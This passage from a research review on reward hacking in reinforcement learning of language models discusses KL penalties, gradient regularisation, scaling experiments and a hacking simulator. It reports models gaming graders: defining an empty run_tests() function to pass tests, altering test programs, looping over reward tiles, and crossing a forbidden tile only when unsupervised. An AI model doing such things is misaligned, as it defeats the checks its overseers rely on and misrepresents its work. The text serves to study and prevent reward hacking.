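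The gold model's scores may also differ from what people want, a limitation that a handwritten true reward does not have. Gao and colleagues point out that their experiment does not capture this difference. The proxies and the gold model have the same type of architecture, so they may share mistakes, and a policy that exploited a shared mistake would appear to be improving.

### Checking a theorem's assumptions

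The same experiment rules out the simple theory that the proxy's error is independent of the true reward and both are normally distributed. Under that theory, true reward would keep rising with the proxy, as in the earlier example with light tails.

Gao and colleagues derive this result and observe that it cannot explain a falling gold reward, so real proxies must violate its assumptions. They suspect the main cause is outputs unlike the proxy's training data. For example, a proxy that has seen only cases where longer answers are better may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. Kwa and colleagues similarly tested the assumption of heavy tails, and the evidence was also against it.

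Theorems about the tilted distribution apply to a trained model only if training ends up close to that distribution. The tilted distribution is fairly easy to study in a large model without any training, by drawing many outputs from the base model, scoring each with the proxy and the true reward, and weighting each by exp(λ × proxy reward). With N samples, this works only up to a KL divergence of ln N nats from the base model, or about 11 nats for 60,000 samples, and it becomes unreliable well before that. Reweighting also can't show where training will end up.

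Ackermann and colleagues have evidence that training can end up somewhere quite different. They trained policies with a KL penalty but periodically replaced the base model in the penalty with the current policy. In theory, each round tilts the previous result by the same λ, so after i rounds the policy is

base(y) · exp(i · λ · r(y)) / Z.

This is also the optimum for a single run with the original base model and a penalty of β/i. If training always reached the optimum, resetting the reference would have the same effect as choosing a weaker penalty.

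In practice, no fixed β that Ackermann and colleagues tried matched the resets. The task was to summarise Reddit posts, and an eight-billion-parameter gold model judged the results. A one-billion-parameter policy trained with resets beat the human-written summaries 78.1% of the time, compared with 62.2% for a policy trained with a fixed reference. The algebra is correct, but the training did not satisfy its assumption. The researchers think the long rounds of training led the policy to regions where small changes in its parameters have little effect on the reward, and where the proxy is more accurate.

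### Does a KL penalty improve true reward?

Gao and colleagues also ran reinforcement learning with several strengths of KL penalty. The penalised runs levelled off sooner, but they had the same gold reward as an unpenalised run at the same KL divergence. The penalty therefore had the same effect on gold reward as stopping early. It did increase the proxy reward at a given KL divergence, as the theory of the tilted distribution predicts. Gao and colleagues warn that the result may depend on their training settings. For instance, PPO's limit on each update slows the drift from the base model even without a penalty.

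Two papers from 2026 seem to disagree about whether a penalty can prevent hacking. *Right in the Right Way* used the arithmetic puzzles in which a model can cheat by altering the test program. The reference model for the penalty was a three-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 trained on demonstrations, 10% of which showed cheating. After GRPO, the hacking rate was above 96% whether the penalty weight β was 0, 0.001 or 0.01.

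The researchers got much better results by training a second model, called a discriminator, to distinguish the policy's solutions from the demonstrations. They multiplied the reward by the discriminator's estimated probability that a solution was a demonstration. Hacking fell to 1%, and true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%. The researchers suggest that once the policy cheated often, cheating became a sign that a solution came from the policy, so the discriminator lowered the reward for cheating.

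Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, found that a stronger penalty could stop hacking completely. They trained Qwen3-4B on programming exercises from the website LeetCode. The grader calls a function named run_tests(), and the model can define this function itself, so an empty one earns full reward. They trained the model with a system prompt (standing instructions that precede each request) describing it as an expert programmer, and then tested it with four different system prompts, including none at all:

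| Training | Accuracy, training prompt | Hacking, training prompt | Accuracy, all four prompts | Hacking, all four prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0% | 0% | 37.3–43.3% | 0% |
| GRPO, no penalty | 45.4% | 49.8% | 43.3–45.4% | 41.8–54.7% |
| GRPO, β = 0.05 | 40.7% | 0% | 38.9–42.0% | 0% |
| GRPO, penalty without the system prompt | 44.2% | 0.2% | 42.7–45.1% | 0–0.2% |

With the ordinary penalty, accuracy stayed within three percentage points of the untrained model under every prompt. The last row shows the method Zhao and colleagues propose, which still rewards the model under the programmer prompt but applies the KL penalty to its answers when there is no system prompt.

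The penalty's effect on hacking is large and consistent. The evidence on accuracy is weaker, because unpenalised GRPO gained only about seven points under the training prompt, and the standard deviation between runs was 6.3 points. Without a system prompt, unpenalised GRPO gained nothing, so the penalty had no improvement to suppress.

### Do the two results conflict?

The simplest explanation is that the two studies lie at different points on one trade-off. A β of 0.05 is five times the largest value in the arithmetic experiment, and it restrained useful learning as well as hacking. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) provides a point between the two studies. It used the same four-billion-parameter model as Zhao and colleagues, with almost the same loophole and training settings, but its usual β was 0.001, and hacking came to dominate many of its runs. None of the three papers tests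 the explanation directly by reporting results across the full range of β from 0.001 to 0.05 on a single task.

The reference models also differ in how often they cheat, and changing β cannot correct for this. If a reference model cheats on a puzzle 10% of the time, always cheating gives a KL divergence of ln 10 = 2.3 nats, or a penalty of 0.023 at β = 0.01. Always giving a correct answer that the reference model gives 10% of the time incurs the same penalty, so no β can prevent the cheating while allowing the correct answer. Always using an exploit that the reference model produces once in a million attempts gives 13.8 nats, so its penalty is at least larger than that for a fairly common correct answer. In the LeetCode experiment, the untrained model never hacked during testing.

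*Right in the Right Way* gives another explanation for the penalty's failure, which is that the penalty acts on single tokens while cheating is a property of the whole output. But the divergences for single tokens add up to the divergence between whole sequences, as in the formula for bigram models. It seems more likely that the penalty fails because it is small for behaviour the reference model already has.

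Both results also differ from the tilted distribution. In the arithmetic experiment, every accepted output has the same reward, so tilting multiplies the probability of every correct answer by a factor of at least one. True accuracy should therefore not fall below the reference model's at any β above zero. But with a hacking rate above 96%, less than 4% of answers are correct, down from 20% before reinforcement learning.

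In the LeetCode experiment, the theory errs in the opposite direction, predicting more hacking than the researchers found. Passing the grader is worth 3 points more than failing it, so at β = 0.05 the optimal policy multiplies the odds of a hack relative to a failure by e⁶⁰. On a problem the model can't solve, even an exploit with a base probability of one in a trillion should become almost certain. GRPO usually rescales rewards, which changes the exponent but not the conclusion. The predictions are for the training problems and the measurements are from new ones, but hacking spread easily to new problems in the unpenalised runs.

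The strong penalty therefore probably worked by slowing training, so that the model did not find the exploit, or did not reinforce it enough, within 200 updates. This is similar to the early stopping that Gao and colleagues described, and a longer run might have ended differently.

The penalty without the system prompt must work indirectly because it doesn't apply to the answers that earn reward. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it makes hacks less likely under every prompt, so training reinforces fewer of them. This would depend on different prompts sharing parameters, as the spread of wrong answers did in the multiplication testbed.

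### Gradient regularisation as an alternative

Ackermann and colleagues penalize large gradients instead of tying the policy to a reference model. At each step, the algorithm computes the gradient, shifts the parameters slightly along it and computes the gradient again. The difference between the two gradients shows how to move towards flatter regions. The second calculation reuses the same sampled answers, so it adds little to the total time. In one set of experiments, it lengthened an update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, while generating the answers took 7.4 seconds.

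They compared the method against a KL penalty on two tasks. AlpacaFarm is a collection of general instructions, scored by how often GPT-4.1 Nano prefers the policy's answer to a reference answer. GSM8K is a set of school math problems, scored by true accuracy. For GSM8K, the training reward came from either a small language model judge or a rule that checked the answer and its format.

| Task and training reward | Policy size | Before training | No regularisation | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
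|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm, reward model | 3 billion | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| GSM8K, language-model judge | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |
| GSM8K, rule | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| GSM8K, rule | 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |

The gradient penalty did best in every row, but its lead varied. In a set of AlpacaFarm experiments with a 1.5-billion-parameter policy, repeated with three reward models, it averaged 29.2%, compared with 27.6% for the KL penalty.

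The table also helps explain why researchers disagree about the KL penalty. The penalty made a large difference when the policy could fool the judge, for example by adding extra brackets and invented formatting tags. With the rule-based reward, it made no difference to the larger policy and lowered the smaller one's score by eight points. On AlpacaFarm, the researchers stopped every run according to its win rate during training, yet the KL penalty still added 8.6 points at the largest size. The penalty did more there than stop training early, unlike in the experiment by Gao and colleagues.

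The case for the gradient penalty depends on these tests rather than on the theorem behind it. The theorem assumes that similar answers have similar true rewards. In mathematics, changing one digit can make a right answer wrong, and Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that such tasks may violate the assumption.

### The same flaw in larger and larger models

Researchers can also connect a toy with a large model by keeping the task fixed and increasing the size of the policy. Çağatan and Zhao did this with their text version of AI Safety Gridworlds, training Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. Before reinforcement learning, all four sizes scored poorly and showed no gap between proxy and true reward comparable to those that appeared later, so the later gaps came from the training.

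In one task, Boat Race, the agent should complete laps of a small circuit. It gets proxy reward for entering certain tiles in the right direction, so it can collect this reward by stepping back and forth over a single tile. Models of every size learned to do this. At both 7 and 14 billion parameters, proxy reward reached about 22 while true reward ended near zero, compared with a maximum of about 50.

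In another task, Absent Supervisor, a short path to the goal crosses a forbidden tile. The true reward always penalizes crossing it, but the proxy reward does so only when a supervisor is present. The two smallest models ended with a true reward near zero. At 7 billion parameters, two of three runs reached a proxy reward of about 25 and a true reward of about 10. At 14 billion, the proxy reward was about 40 and the true reward about 25.

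By these rounded figures, the gap is 15 points at both sizes, although Çağatan and Zhao describe it as narrower in the largest model. The gap comes entirely from penalties that the agent escapes when unsupervised. A constant gap with higher rewards would fit a model that has learned to avoid the tile when supervised but still crosses it when unsupervised. If so, the larger model's higher true reward doesn't show that the flaw affects it less.

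The researchers tried to help the models find better strategies by giving them credit for individual steps, prompting them to explore, showing them more of their own history and rewarding randomness. None of these changes removed the hacking. The researchers argue that the models understand the grid well enough to immediately find an easy source of reward, and that training then reinforces using it before the models try anything else.

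The evidence for a trend is still limited. The largest model is less than ten times the size of the smallest, and the 14-billion-parameter runs on these two tasks stopped before converging. Every size used the same learning rate, although the best rate may depend on size. The KL penalty was also fixed, at β = 0.01, so the results don't show whether a stronger one would have helped. Results were also mixed for much larger models that weren't trained on the task. In Boat Race, GPT-5-mini fell into a loop between two tiles, while a Qwen3 reasoning model with 235 billion parameters completed laps and came close to the maximum true reward. Çağatan and Zhao leave it to future work to show that the results apply to agents that write code or use tools.

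### Fitting a simulator to real runs

The designer of a toy model usually chooses how strongly prompts influence each other. Deng and colleagues estimate this from real training runs instead. Their simulator, SimHack, predicts when hacking will take over, which they define as the first step where at least half of the sampled outputs are hacks.

SimHack doesn't contain a language model. For each of 992 programming problems, it stores the probabilities that the policy's output is correct, a hack or something else. A simulated training step works as follows:

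1. It selects the problems scheduled for that step and draws a set of outcomes for each from the stored probabilities.
2. It compares the reward for each outcome with the average for that problem, as GRPO does.
3. It uses these comparisons to adjust the probabilities for all 992 problems, including those not in the batch.

The adjustments depend on how strongly a correct answer or a hack on one problem affects each of the others. Estimating a separate number for each of nearly a million pairs of problems would require far too much data, so each problem has two short lists of numbers, one for how it influences other problems and one for how they influence it. Deng and colleagues choose these numbers to make the outcomes recorded in the real runs as probable as possible.

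They fitted SimHack to ten runs of a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters. They then predicted results for eight training set-ups with the four-billion-parameter model, which differed in the order of the problems, the learning rate or the number of outputs per problem. The only information about the larger model was a sample of its outputs before reinforcement learning. For comparison, they also tried to predict the results of five real runs of each set-up from five other real runs of the same set-up:

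| Prediction from | Median error in the takeover step | Rank correlation across set-ups |
|---|---|---|
| SimHack | 11.3% | 0.85 |
| Five real runs | 23.5% | 0.67 |

Here the error compares the predicted median takeover step with the observed one, averaged over the eight set-ups. Real runs have a larger error because the takeover step varies so much between seeds that five runs give only a rough estimate of the median. In one set-up, both methods had an error of exactly zero, probably because hacking never took over and every run was assigned the final step as its value. Without that set-up, SimHack still has the lower error, at about 12.9% compared with 26.9% for real runs.

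Deng and colleagues also used the simulator to pick four promising orders for the problems. In real training, hacking took over 96.6% later on average with these orders than with four standard ones. Starting with easy problems, a common practice, led to an earlier takeover than many of the alternatives. A higher hacking rate before training did not always mean an earlier takeover, which agrees with the toy finding that the initial hacked share was not enough to predict the outcome.

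These predictions apply only when the new runs use problems from the same collection and researchers already know the exploit well enough to label it in the records. Deng and colleagues say that SimHack is not an exact substitute for full training, and some simulated runs differ noticeably from the real ones. SimHack also doesn't take the strength of the KL penalty as an input, so in its present form it can't predict what would happen between β = 0.001 and β = 0.05.

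### Questions to ask about a claimed transfer

These cases suggest some questions for anyone reading a claim that a toy result applies to a large model:

- Who or what measured true reward in the large model? A gold reward model may share the proxy's mistakes.
- Does the claim assume that training reaches the tilted distribution? The experiments with reference resets, arithmetic puzzles and LeetCode problems all suggest that it often doesn't.
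- How often did the reference model already use the exploit? A value of β that works with a clean reference model may fail with one that sometimes cheats.
- Did useful learning continue when hacking stopped, and would a longer run have given the same result?
- Which settings stayed fixed as the model grew, and did the largest runs finish?
- Did the researchers make the prediction before seeing the results, and does it concern a direction, the shape of a curve or an exact number?
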